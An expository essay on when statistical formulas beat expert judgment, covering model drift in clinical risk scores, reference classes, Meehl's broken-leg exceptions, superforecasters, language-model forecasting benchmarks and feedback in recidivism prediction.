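Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The area under the curve ranged from .82 to .92, compared with .65 to .84 for the old version at the same sites. Local tuning may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed other faults. For example, the old version used antibiotics as a cue, but a patient on antibiotics often has a doctor who already suspects an infection. Wong and colleagues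 did not test the new version without tuning, so the effect of tuning alone is unknown.

The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases still differed a good deal between sites, with a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Losing the level or losing the weights

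Slower drift can do much less damage. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) divided 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive-care units between 2010 and 2020 into five consecutive periods. They tested 48 patient characteristics and found that the link with death had changed across the periods for 22 of them.

The link between high blood pressure and death even reversed. In the first period, patients with the condition had lower odds of dying than other patients (an odds ratio of 0.85), but in the later periods their odds were higher. Liberski and colleagues doubt that the condition itself became more dangerous. The share of patients recorded as having it rose from 37.5 to 61.1 per cent, so they were no longer the same sort of patient. The participating units had also changed. Only six of the 22 shifts remained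 significant both when adjusted for the patients' other characteristics and when separately adjusted for the units.

Liberski and colleagues also built a formula from 37 of the characteristics, fitted it to the earlier periods and tested it on the next one. Its ability to rank patients did not decline. To see what had gone wrong with the size of its predictions, they used a standard check:

log-odds of death = *a* + *b* × (log-odds predicted by the formula)

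If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the predicted risks are right on average. In the last period *a* was about −0.20, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50 per cent had an actual risk of about 45 per cent. Overall, the formula predicted that 44.4 per cent of patients would die, and 40.5 per cent did. But *b* stayed between 0.99 and 1.19 throughout, so the weights still applied. Liberski and colleagues call this level drift, as opposed to structural drift, in which the weights stop applying.

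The formula kept working even though the relations between many individual cues and the outcome changed. Much of this change came from changes in the patients, which a formula with 37 cues partly takes into account. Some weights within the formula also shifted, but the work on equal weights showed that moderate errors in weights often reduce accuracy only slightly.

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that estimates a veteran's risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. The US Veterans Health Administration calculates it for more than five million people. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per cent for the 2020 scores. The score's performance did not drift significantly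 before the pandemic.

Most of this fall occurred because a smaller share of veterans went into hospital or died. The score sorted veterans about as well as before. It is a percentile rank, so it always puts 10 veterans in every 100 in the top tenth. In the first year, 3.8 in every 100 went into hospital or died, and the top tenth contained 48 per cent of them, or 1.8 people. In the last year it again contained 48 per cent, but of only 3.0 people, which is 1.4. The change still had practical consequences, because the administration uses the high-risk group to track who receives palliative care, and the group now contained more people who were not about to fall seriously ill.

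*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, found that calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, tended to fail early. The decline coincided more consistently with signs that working routines had changed than with changes in the patients.

### Simple rules in an unstable world

Katsikopoulos and colleagues, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, draw a general lesson from the flu case that they call the unstable-world principle: complex algorithms do well in stable situations such as chess or face recognition, and simple rules tend to do well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. One of their examples is a rule managers used to predict that past customers would buy again if they had bought something in the last nine months. The rule was wrong 23 per cent of the time at an airline and 17 per cent at a clothing firm,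 compared with 27 and 25 per cent for a standard statistical model. The two tied at an online CD shop.

The evidence does not support extending the principle from simple rules to human judgment. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 1998 book by William Sherden, who found that economists beat simple rules at forecasting stable quantities such as government spending, but that simple rules did better on volatile ones such as interest rates. The flu comparison did not include human forecasters. Its recency rule imitates people's habit of relying on recent experience, but it is a fixed formula.

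Simple rules also have little or nothing to overfit, which is an advantage even when conditions don't change. A simple rule may therefore beat a complex model only because the complex model had too few cases to learn from. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that both explanations, change and overfitting, could apply to Google Flu Trends, but say they are hard to separate because Google kept the algorithm secret.

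Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the recency rule did well because it adapts, not because it is simple. To illustrate, suppose a quantity varies around a fixed average with variance σ², independently from week to week. A formula that always forecasts this average has a mean squared error of σ². The recency rule's error is 2σ², because both last week's value and this week's contain noise. If the average then shifts permanently by *d*, the formula's error rises to σ² + *d*² until someone corrects it. The recency rule's error rises for one week and then returns to 2σ², which is lower than the uncorrected formula's error whenever *d* is larger than σ.

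Both methods in this example are very simple, but only one of them recovers. The recency rule has weaknesses too. If infections double every week, for example, it always forecasts half the true figure. In their reply to the commentaries, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) proposed a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic.

Forecasting competitions give some support to both simple and complex methods. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported that simple methods had predicted better than complex ones across 111 time series. Critics objected, and Makridakis responded with larger competitions that anyone could enter. Katsikopoulos and colleagues count these competitions, including the fourth, M4, as further evidence for simple methods. M4 covered 61 methods and 100,000 series, and Castle points out that a highly complex method won it.

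The winning method, by Slawek Smyl, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a technique that updates its estimate of the current level after each new value:

new level = *α* × (latest value) + (1 − *α*) × (old level)

When *α* is 1, this is the recency rule. Smyl therefore added a complex method to an adaptive one, which fits Castle's account better than it fits the idea of a contest between simple and complex methods. A direct test of the unstable-world principle would require separate results for series that had shifted and series that had not, rather than an overall ranking.

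### Keeping a formula up to date

Experts' knowledge can go out of date too. A Polish doctor who learned in 2011 that intensive-care patients with high blood pressure tended to do better would soon have been wrong, and might not have noticed without counting cases. When a formula fails after a change, experts have the advantage only if they cope better with the same change. None of these studies followed experts' forecasts through such a change.

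People have one clear advantage because they can learn why a relation has changed before any outcomes arrive. A clerk at the rail company who hears that the offices have gone remote can stop using the rule that day. The Michigan nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause the alerts within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. But the nurses had noticed the number of alerts, which a computer can also count.

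The formula's predictions are all on record, so its owners can measure and correct its errors. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists several things they can monitor, including the incoming cues, the predictions and the eventual outcomes. Cues and predictions are quick to check, but checking them can miss the most damaging changes. When the rail company's customers begin working from home, its customer list and the rule's predictions stay the same, and only ticket sales reveal the problem. The owners therefore need outcomes recorded under an unchanged definition, and the more outcomes they have and the faster these arrive, the sooner they can detect a decline.

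Somebody must also decide in advance how large an error is acceptable and who may act on it. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends adjusting *a* and *b* in the equation above first, and refitting the whole formula only if that is not enough. Adjusting two numbers requires far fewer new cases than estimating 37 weights. Recalibration would not help with the veterans' score, however, because it normally leaves everyone in the same order, so the same people would be in the top tenth. Kolla and colleagues recommend refitting after large, lasting changes, but this requires cases from after the change, and there are hardly any immediately after a sudden break. The owners may then have to switch the formula off or use something that adapts faster.

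Many health systems lack the equipment and expertise for routine monitoring. American and European regulators encourage such monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline.

Using a formula can also distort the data used to check it. For example, a sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study used such orders to help define a case of sepsis, so an alert could prompt the orders that helped it count as correct. If early treatment prevents the illness, a useful alert counts as a false alarm. The rate of sepsis at the four health systems did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the first effect was small. Running both versions without showing anyone the scores would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

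## Repeated cases, rare exceptions and one-off events

After a sudden change in the relation between cues and outcomes, there are few new cases for refitting a formula. For some questions, cases are scarce from the start. A clinic may see a certain combination of symptoms three times in 20 years, and a war between two particular countries may happen once or never. Experts often think such cases should be left to them because a formula needs many similar cases, but it is less clear that a person can judge well without them.

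### How many cases a formula needs

The Wherry-Lord correction, which removes the part of a regression equation's apparent success that is due to chance, can also be written as

corrected *R*² = 1 − (1 − *R*²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1).

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the equation appears to account for, *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number of cues. Suppose an equation with ten cues has an *R*² of .30. If it was fitted to 50 cases, the corrected *R*² is 1 − .70 × 49/39, or about .12. If it was fitted to 500 cases, the corrected *R*² is 1 − .70 × 499/489, or about .29. Luck therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent success with 50 cases, but almost none with 500.

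Even this correction overstates how well an equation fitted to a small sample will predict. It estimates how well the best possible weights would do, but the equation uses weights fitted to the old cases, which contain errors. A stricter correction by the statistician Charles Stein estimates how well those fitted weights would predict new cases. The table applies both corrections to the same equation.

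| Cases | Best possible weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | .12 | −.13 |
| 100 | .22 | .12 |
| 200 | .26 | .22 |
| 500 | .29 | .27 |

A negative figure means the forecasts would be worse than predicting the average for everyone. With 50 cases, it would be better to use fewer cues or weight them all equally. With only two cues, the first correction would reduce the original .30 only to .27, even with 50 cases.

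Rare outcomes make the problem worse. If 1 per cent of borrowers defaulted, a file of 1,000 loans contains only ten examples of the outcome the bank wants to predict.

People are bad at sensing when a sample is too small. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1969 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic research problems. They chose badly when they followed their intuition, although they knew the relevant rules.

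The cases do not have to be identical. Ten yes-or-no cues can occur in 1,024 combinations, so 500 cases leave at least 524 combinations with no example. The equation can still forecast the outcome for a person with one of these combinations, because it estimates the effect of each cue from all 500 cases and adds the effects up. This works as long as the effects are roughly additive.

### Choosing a reference class

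A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to learn from. Every case belongs to many reference classes. A theatre fund that wants to know whether a new comedy will cover its costs could look at all plays, all comedies, comedies by new writers or plays that opened in November, and each class would give a different success rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but a narrower class has fewer cases, so its statistics are less reliable.

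Suppose that 30 per cent of the 1,000 plays in the fund's records covered their costs, and that the long-run rate for comedies by new writers is 40 per cent. For such a comedy, the rate for all plays is wrong by 10 percentage points, a squared error of .01. A rate calculated from *n* of these comedies has no such bias, but its variance is .40 × .60/*n*, which falls below .01 only when *n* is more than 24. With a dozen comedies on file, the fund would on average be closer to the true rate if it used the rate for all plays, even though new writers' comedies cover their costs more often.

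A compromise does better than either class. If *d* is the true difference between the two rates and *v* is the variance of the narrow one, the best weight to give the narrow rate is

*w* = *d*²/(*d*² + *v*).

With 12 comedies, *v* is .02 and *w* is one third. If six of the 12 had covered their costs, the fund's estimate would be a third of the way from 30 to 50 per cent, or about 37 per cent. The fund would not know *d*, but could estimate it from how much one kind of play typically differs from another in its other records.

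Dawes and colleagues give a real example of the same method, Donald Rubin's 1980 analysis of 82 American law schools. Rubin predicted students' performance from their undergraduate grades and admission test scores. He calculated separate weights for each school, then moved them part of the way towards the average for all the schools. With new data, the adjusted weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights.

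Experts use reference classes too, though they rarely write them down. Dawes and colleagues point out that even someone who claims to judge a person purely by intuition will defend the judgment by citing experience with similar people.

### Whether a frequency applies to one case

A common objection to statistical prediction is that a frequency describes a group and so does not apply to any one member of it. On this view, a particular parolee will either reoffend or not, even if 25 per cent of similar parolees do. Dawes (1999) attributes a related view to Gerd Gigerenzer, that probabilities apply to collections of events and not to single ones.

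In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl used Russian roulette to answer the objection that frequencies have no bearing on unique events. A person who must play once can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The game is a unique event for that player, so anyone who accepts the objection should not mind which gun they get. In their 1993 chapter, Dawes and colleagues make a similar point about the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine. There would have been no reason to run the trial if results from groups did not apply to individuals.

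The roulette example shows that a frequency should guide a choice about a single event. It does not settle what a probability of one in six means for one pull of the trigger, and a person could agree with Gigerenzer on that question and still choose the gun with one bullet. The example is unusually simple because spinning the cylinder makes the six chambers interchangeable, so nobody can dispute the reference class. With a parolee, someone first has to decide whose records are relevant, and two careful analysts may choose differently. A critic of a formula therefore has better grounds for questioning its reference class than for rejecting frequencies altogether.

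### The broken leg

Sometimes a single fact shows that a case does not belong with the others. In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula, which does not account for broken legs because nobody in the original sample had one. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not contain. A driverless car can face the same kind of problem in an unusual road scene.

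It is tempting to take the example as a general licence for experts to overrule formulas. Meehl did not, because a broken leg differs in four ways from the facts that clinicians usually cite:

- Anyone can establish that a leg is broken, whereas two clinicians may not agree that a patient has, for example, repressed hostility.
- The link between a broken leg and staying at home is almost perfect, and a vast number of cases support it.
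- The effect hardly depends on the person's other characteristics. A broken leg keeps both shy and sociable professors at home.
- The inference needs no disputed theory, whereas a clinician's exception often relies on a theory of personality that other clinicians reject.

A new fact must be strong evidence to reverse a confident forecast. If a formula gives the professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema, the odds are 9 to 1. If the formula's cues do not already reflect the new fact, we can use Bayes' rule and divide those odds by how many times more common the fact is among people who stay at home than among people who go out. If headaches are three times as common among those who stay at home, a headache reduces the odds to 3 to 1, which is still a 75 per cent chance of going. A fact must be more than nine times as common among those who stay at home to reverse the forecast. A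 broken leg easily meets this standard, but few of the things an expert notices about a person would.

Dawes tested some claimed exceptions when he was on the committee that chose graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. As Dawes and colleagues tell it, a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55 per cent of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. The next year, Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off. He then secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a strength not reflected in their grades and test scores. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of them highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For each of these applicants, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

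The special strengths were real but not rare enough to justify an exception. However, the test relied on the committee's own ratings, so it could not reveal an applicant who would have done brilliantly but whom everyone underrated.

Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen tested whether knowledge of a subject helps people spot exceptions. They asked participants which baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award from 1940 to 1961, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used this rule less often. Following the rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers, and both groups averaged fewer. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have run few studies of this kind.

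An organisation can check the exceptions its experts make to a formula by counting how many were right. Suppose an expert reverses 40 of the formula's yes-or-no forecasts and is right 15 times. The formula would have been right the other 25 times, so the reversals led to ten fewer correct forecasts. The 40 cases form a reference class even if they have nothing in common except that the expert thought they were exceptional.

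### Three files

Experts often make an exception because a case has a rare combination of ordinary facts. Meehl considered a clinician who suspects that a patient's combination is special but finds only three earlier patients with it in the files. Treatment might have succeeded for one of the three.

The observed success rate is 33 per cent, but the true rate could be almost anything. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the rate *p* at which one or more successes in three would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

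1 − (1 − *p*)³ = .025, so *p* is about .01.

The upper end is the rate at which one success or none would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = .025, so *p* is about .91.

One success in three files rules out only the most extreme success rates. Ten successes in 30 would have given an interval of about .17 to .53, and 100 in 300 about .28 to .39. If a formula gives the patient a 70 per cent chance of success, the three files are no reason to abandon it, because if 70 per cent were exactly right, about 22 per cent of such groups of three would still have one success or none.

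The clinician's memory does not help either if the clinician has seen only the same three patients. There is no direct evidence of how well the formula works for this combination, but it has been tested on the wider class of patients, which is some reason to use it by default.

Rare combinations are common when taken together, since almost everyone is unusual in some way, so a formula's record already includes many unusual people. If the formula was right about 70 per cent of the patients in a test, all of the patients had their own oddities, and some of these no doubt account for the 30 per cent it got wrong. A clinician who argues that formulas must be wrong about a great many people because of such oddities still has to show that a person can tell beforehand which ones matter. With only three files on patients with a given combination, the clinician would need a good theory of why the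 combination changes the outcome.

### Prediction from theory

Meehl used the first atomic bomb as an example of a prediction that needed no earlier cases. No such bomb had gone off before July 1945, so physicists had no frequency to consult, but they had good reason to expect an explosion. A prediction of this kind mainly requires a theory that is close to the truth and covers everything that makes a large difference to the outcome, and the ability to measure those things in the case at hand. Meehl did not think the theories available to clinical psychologists came near this standard.

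The physicists had no earlier bomb explosions to study, but they had measured neutrons splitting atoms in the laboratory, and they used theory to work out how these reactions would add up in a bomb. A good theory does not remove the need for repeated observations, but it lets people use observations of the parts to predict a whole they have never seen. Such a prediction may still be very uncertain. The scientists at Los Alamos held a betting pool on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual figure was a little over 20,000 tons.

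The steps in theories about people and governments are usually much less certain. Suppose a diplomat expects a bad harvest to cause bread riots, the riots to split the army, the split to produce a coup, and the coup to end an alliance. If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance once the one before it has happened, the whole sequence has only a 41 per cent chance. The alliance could also end in ways the diplomat's theory doesn't cover.

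A theory's ability to explain past events is poor evidence that it can predict new ones. Dawes and colleagues note that people who know an outcome can usually find earlier events that seem to have led to it, but they seldom look for cases in which similar events were followed by a different outcome. A better test is whether people using the theory have correctly predicted outcomes in advance, ideally ones that someone without the theory would not have predicted.

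### One-off questions with a fixed resolution

Geopolitical events are hard for both formulas and experts to predict. There may be few close precedents and no strong theory for predicting whether a particular government will fall by the end of the year. But forecasters can agree on the question's exact wording beforehand, so that everyone will accept the answer when the date arrives.

This fixed resolution makes it possible to score forecasts of very different one-off events together, as a series. The outcome of one event cannot show whether a 70 per cent forecast was right or wrong, but if a forecaster makes 100 such forecasts, about 70 of the events should occur.

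Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares simple rules with forecasts by 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Many of the questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. One rule gave each answer an equal chance. Others relied on how often each outcome had occurred in the past or assumed that recent trends would continue. The experts were at best slightly better than the equal-chance rule, and they did not beat simple extrapolation.

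The extrapolation rules could work because they used a very broad reference class. Nobody had records of many cases like the Soviet Union in 1988, but there were plenty of records of how often things in general stay the same. The experts knew far more about each country, but they probably treated too many details as "broken legs", rare exceptions that justify overriding a statistical prediction.

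Later research produced more favourable results for human forecasters. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. After the first year, the researchers grouped roughly the most accurate 2 per cent into teams and called them superforecasters.

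Meehl worried that the best clinician in a study might just be the luckiest, and thought only another round of forecasts could settle the question. If the superforecasters had only been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but as a group they remained far ahead of the other volunteers. About 30 per cent of them dropped out of the top group from one year to the next, so luck played some part.

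These results are consistent with Tetlock's earlier ones. He had chosen the 284 experts for their profession, whereas the superforecasters qualified by forecasting accurately. The superforecasters' questions also mostly concerned the next year or less, and they could revise their forecasts as news came in. The tournaments show that some people are skilled at forecasting one-off events, but they leave open whether these people would beat a good formula, because nobody had one for many of the questions.

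### Language models against the best forecasters

The newest competitors are language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually run inside a program that has them search for news, break the question into parts and combine several forecasts. They have improved very quickly. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters using the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores .25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of .101 for the best model and .081 for the superforecasters, and projected that the models would catch up in late 2026.

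AI models appear to have caught up with superforecasters a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question, which differ in how many similar cases there are. Its dataset questions come from templates applied to long-running records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Answering these is close to ordinary statistical prediction, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on them by May. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI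 system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

The market questions are easier than they appear because forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August had scored worse than that price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5 per cent level. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price, so their parity may mean that both stayed close to the estimate traders had already reached.

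The human baseline is also disputed. Superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions from those given to current systems, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

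Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoid the frozen baseline because people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring contest, in which ten professional forecasters with excellent records faced a team of ten bots on 99 questions. One question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so good luck in the contest itself could not earn a bot a place on the team. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

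Metaculus scores a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes by

100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability),

so a negative score means that the bots gave a lower probability to what actually happened. The table shows the average scores that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports for six seasons. The last column converts each score into a typical difference in probability, treating every question as if it were a yes-or-no one.

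| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant (*p* = .935). That result implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so a modest advantage for either side could have gone undetected, though a gap like the one in 2025 would have shown up. Human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

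A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Averaging had improved the judgments of Goldberg's 29 clinicians, but it removes only errors that differ between forecasters, and the weaker bots probably made many of the same errors.

Reports of individual successes are weaker evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of an AI forecasting company says its system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. It is hard to say how much of this was skill without knowing how many other systems lost money.

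### Broad training in place of similar cases

A language model runs without human discretion, like a formula, but nobody has fitted it to a table of earlier cases of the event in question. It would not count as actuarial under Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 definition, because nobody has established the relation between its particular inputs and the outcome. The tournaments are therefore not simply another win for statistical prediction, and they raise the possibility that training on an enormous range of text can take the place of a long series of similar cases.

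The best bots now answer questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about as well as professionals do, even though no file of past cases would support a regression equation for each question. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) offers an explanation. People use their judgment partly because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can look up historical rates for almost every part of a question. In half an hour it can do research that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, a system made by Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board.

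If this is right, the systems still rely on similar cases, assembling a new reference class for each question from whatever records exist. A careful human forecaster does the same, but more slowly. The systems would then have less of an advantage when there are no relevant records, or when conditions have changed since the records were made.

Progress in AI may be an example. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, though Alexander reports that some experts see no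 special problem.

Reference classes also matter when judging the forecasters themselves. A system's good record on questions about what will happen is a reason to trust it on more questions of that sort, but a weaker reason to trust its answer to a conditional question, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won an election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually at such questions, and thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

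Someone deciding how to vote would also want to know whether the party's victory would cause the crash, which is even harder to establish. A weak economy might both help the party to win and lead to a crash, so even a correct conditional forecast could mislead. Nobody can rerun the election with a different winner and compare the results. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on as many times as they like. This gives them many outcomes for what would otherwise be a one-off event, although a forecaster who does well in the game may still do badly with real governments.

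## Outcome feedback and its speed

Outcome feedback means learning how a predicted case turned out. It can teach an expert, provide data for fitting a formula, and reveal that an expert or a formula has begun to fail. Researchers who test forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv don't have to wait years for results, but in many professions results come much more slowly, and some forecasters never see them. Delay seriously hinders teaching and noticing failure, but it hinders fitting much less.

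### Old records and new learners

Suppose a charity lends to 20 new businesses a year and wants to predict which will still be trading two years later. A new loan officer gets no results for the first two years, and by then may not remember what seemed promising about the first applicants. After ten years, the officer will have seen how 160 loans turned out. A statistician who joins on the same day as the officer can use the charity's past records immediately. If the charity has kept good records for 17 years, the statistician starts with 300 loans whose results are known.

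Delay still affects the formula indirectly, because the longer an outcome takes, the more conditions can change before anyone uses the formula. The newest loan with a known result is two years old. A formula for predicting ten-year cancer survival has to use data from patients diagnosed at least ten years ago, and doctors may since have replaced the treatments those patients received.

People who use a formula can correct its weights as results come in, but Dawes and colleagues doubt that many clinical psychologists check their forecasts against what happened to their clients years later. Psychologists who do check, but without a written record of the forecast, may misremember what they predicted, because people who know an outcome tend to believe they expected it.

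### Practice with immediate answers

Quick and complete feedback did not bring judges up to the level of a formula in a study by Rorer and Goldberg, which suggests that a lack of feedback is not the main reason experts lose to formulas. The task was to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by their MMPI profiles. According to a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, Rorer and Goldberg gave judges a packet of 300 new profiles, each with the correct diagnosis on the back. The judges went through the packet repeatedly, making up to 4,000 practice judgments, but none of them then equalled the 70 per cent accuracy of Goldberg's rule on the test cases. Rorer and Goldberg also told some of the judges, including all the experts, what the rule concluded about each profile. Those judges generally improved a little, but each would have done better by always following the rule.

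Making 4,000 judgments from 300 profiles meant seeing each profile about 13 times, so the judges had only 300 separate cases to learn from. That would still have been enough to fit a formula, since it is about 27 cases for each of the 11 MMPI scales. Dawes thought fitted weights might need 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights.

A judge who checks the answer on the back of a profile learns that a diagnosis was wrong, but not which scale was misleading or whether the patient was an exception. A judge who worked out Goldberg's rule and followed it perfectly would still be wrong three times in ten, and would get five profiles in a row right only 17 per cent of the time. Such a judge could easily conclude that the rule was faulty and try something else.

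*Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) reports on a study in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a rule that was 70 per cent accurate. People with incentives to do well were more willing to abandon the rule, and did worse, than those without incentives.

In their own experiments, Hogarth and colleagues varied how harshly the feedback treated mistakes. Participants saw a number, chose another number in response, and received a score:

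points = 500 − *a* × (choice − correct answer)²

The participants didn't know how the experimenters calculated the points. Someone who missed the correct answer by 50 received 475 points when *a* was .01 but lost 750 when *a* was .50. Participants did best when *a* was in between. When it is very low, nearly every choice earns close to 500 points, so there is little to learn from the score. When it is high, most scores are discouraging, and Hogarth and colleagues argue that people respond by continually changing their strategy. Unlike the judges with the MMPI packet, these participants never saw the correct answer, so their results were harder to interpret. But in both experiments, a bad result could come from either a wrong strategy or a good strategy applied to an unlucky case.

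### Predicting who will reoffend

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported an experiment in which people with no special training did as well as COMPAS, a commercial formula that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid recruited participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether they were right.

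Individual participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, with scores ranging from 38 to 80 per cent. Dressel and Farid then took a majority vote among the 20 people who had judged each defendant. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the vote was right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The participants had seven pieces of information about each defendant, compared with 137 for COMPAS.

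Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the data and found that the participants had done less well than the hit rates suggested. Courts often want a probability rather than a yes or no, so Bansak treated the share of participants who predicted a new crime as the group's probability. These probabilities were too extreme, and those from two statistical models were much closer to the true rates. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because they were not asked for probabilities. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, and the group's probability will be 100 per cent.

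Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, did ask for probabilities. They also suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for people by giving them immediate feedback, a short list of strong cues and a group in which almost half of the defendants reoffended. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions in experiments where 645 participants made 50 predictions each. They randomly chose who received feedback, and paid participants according to their Brier scores.

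The table shows the percentage of correct predictions about the defendants that Dressel and Farid had used. In the feedback condition, Lin and colleagues counted only each person's last ten answers, to allow time for learning.

| Outcome | Share rearrested | People, no feedback | People, feedback | COMPAS | New statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
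| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference when people predicted rearrest of any kind, and even without feedback they did nearly as well as COMPAS. When they predicted rearrest for violent crime, feedback raised their accuracy by 23 percentage points. But they were still less accurate than if they had predicted that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime, which would have been right 89 per cent of the time.

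Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told participants that the rate of violent rearrest was 11 per cent. Participants without feedback were right only 60 per cent of the time, so they must have predicted a violent rearrest for between 29 and 51 per cent of defendants. Those with feedback gradually predicted fewer rearrests. Feedback therefore seems to have corrected the general level of their forecasts, as recalibration does for a formula. It is less clear that feedback helped them distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, because Lin and colleagues compared rankings only for participants without feedback. They excluded the others because those participants changed how they used the probability scale during the task.

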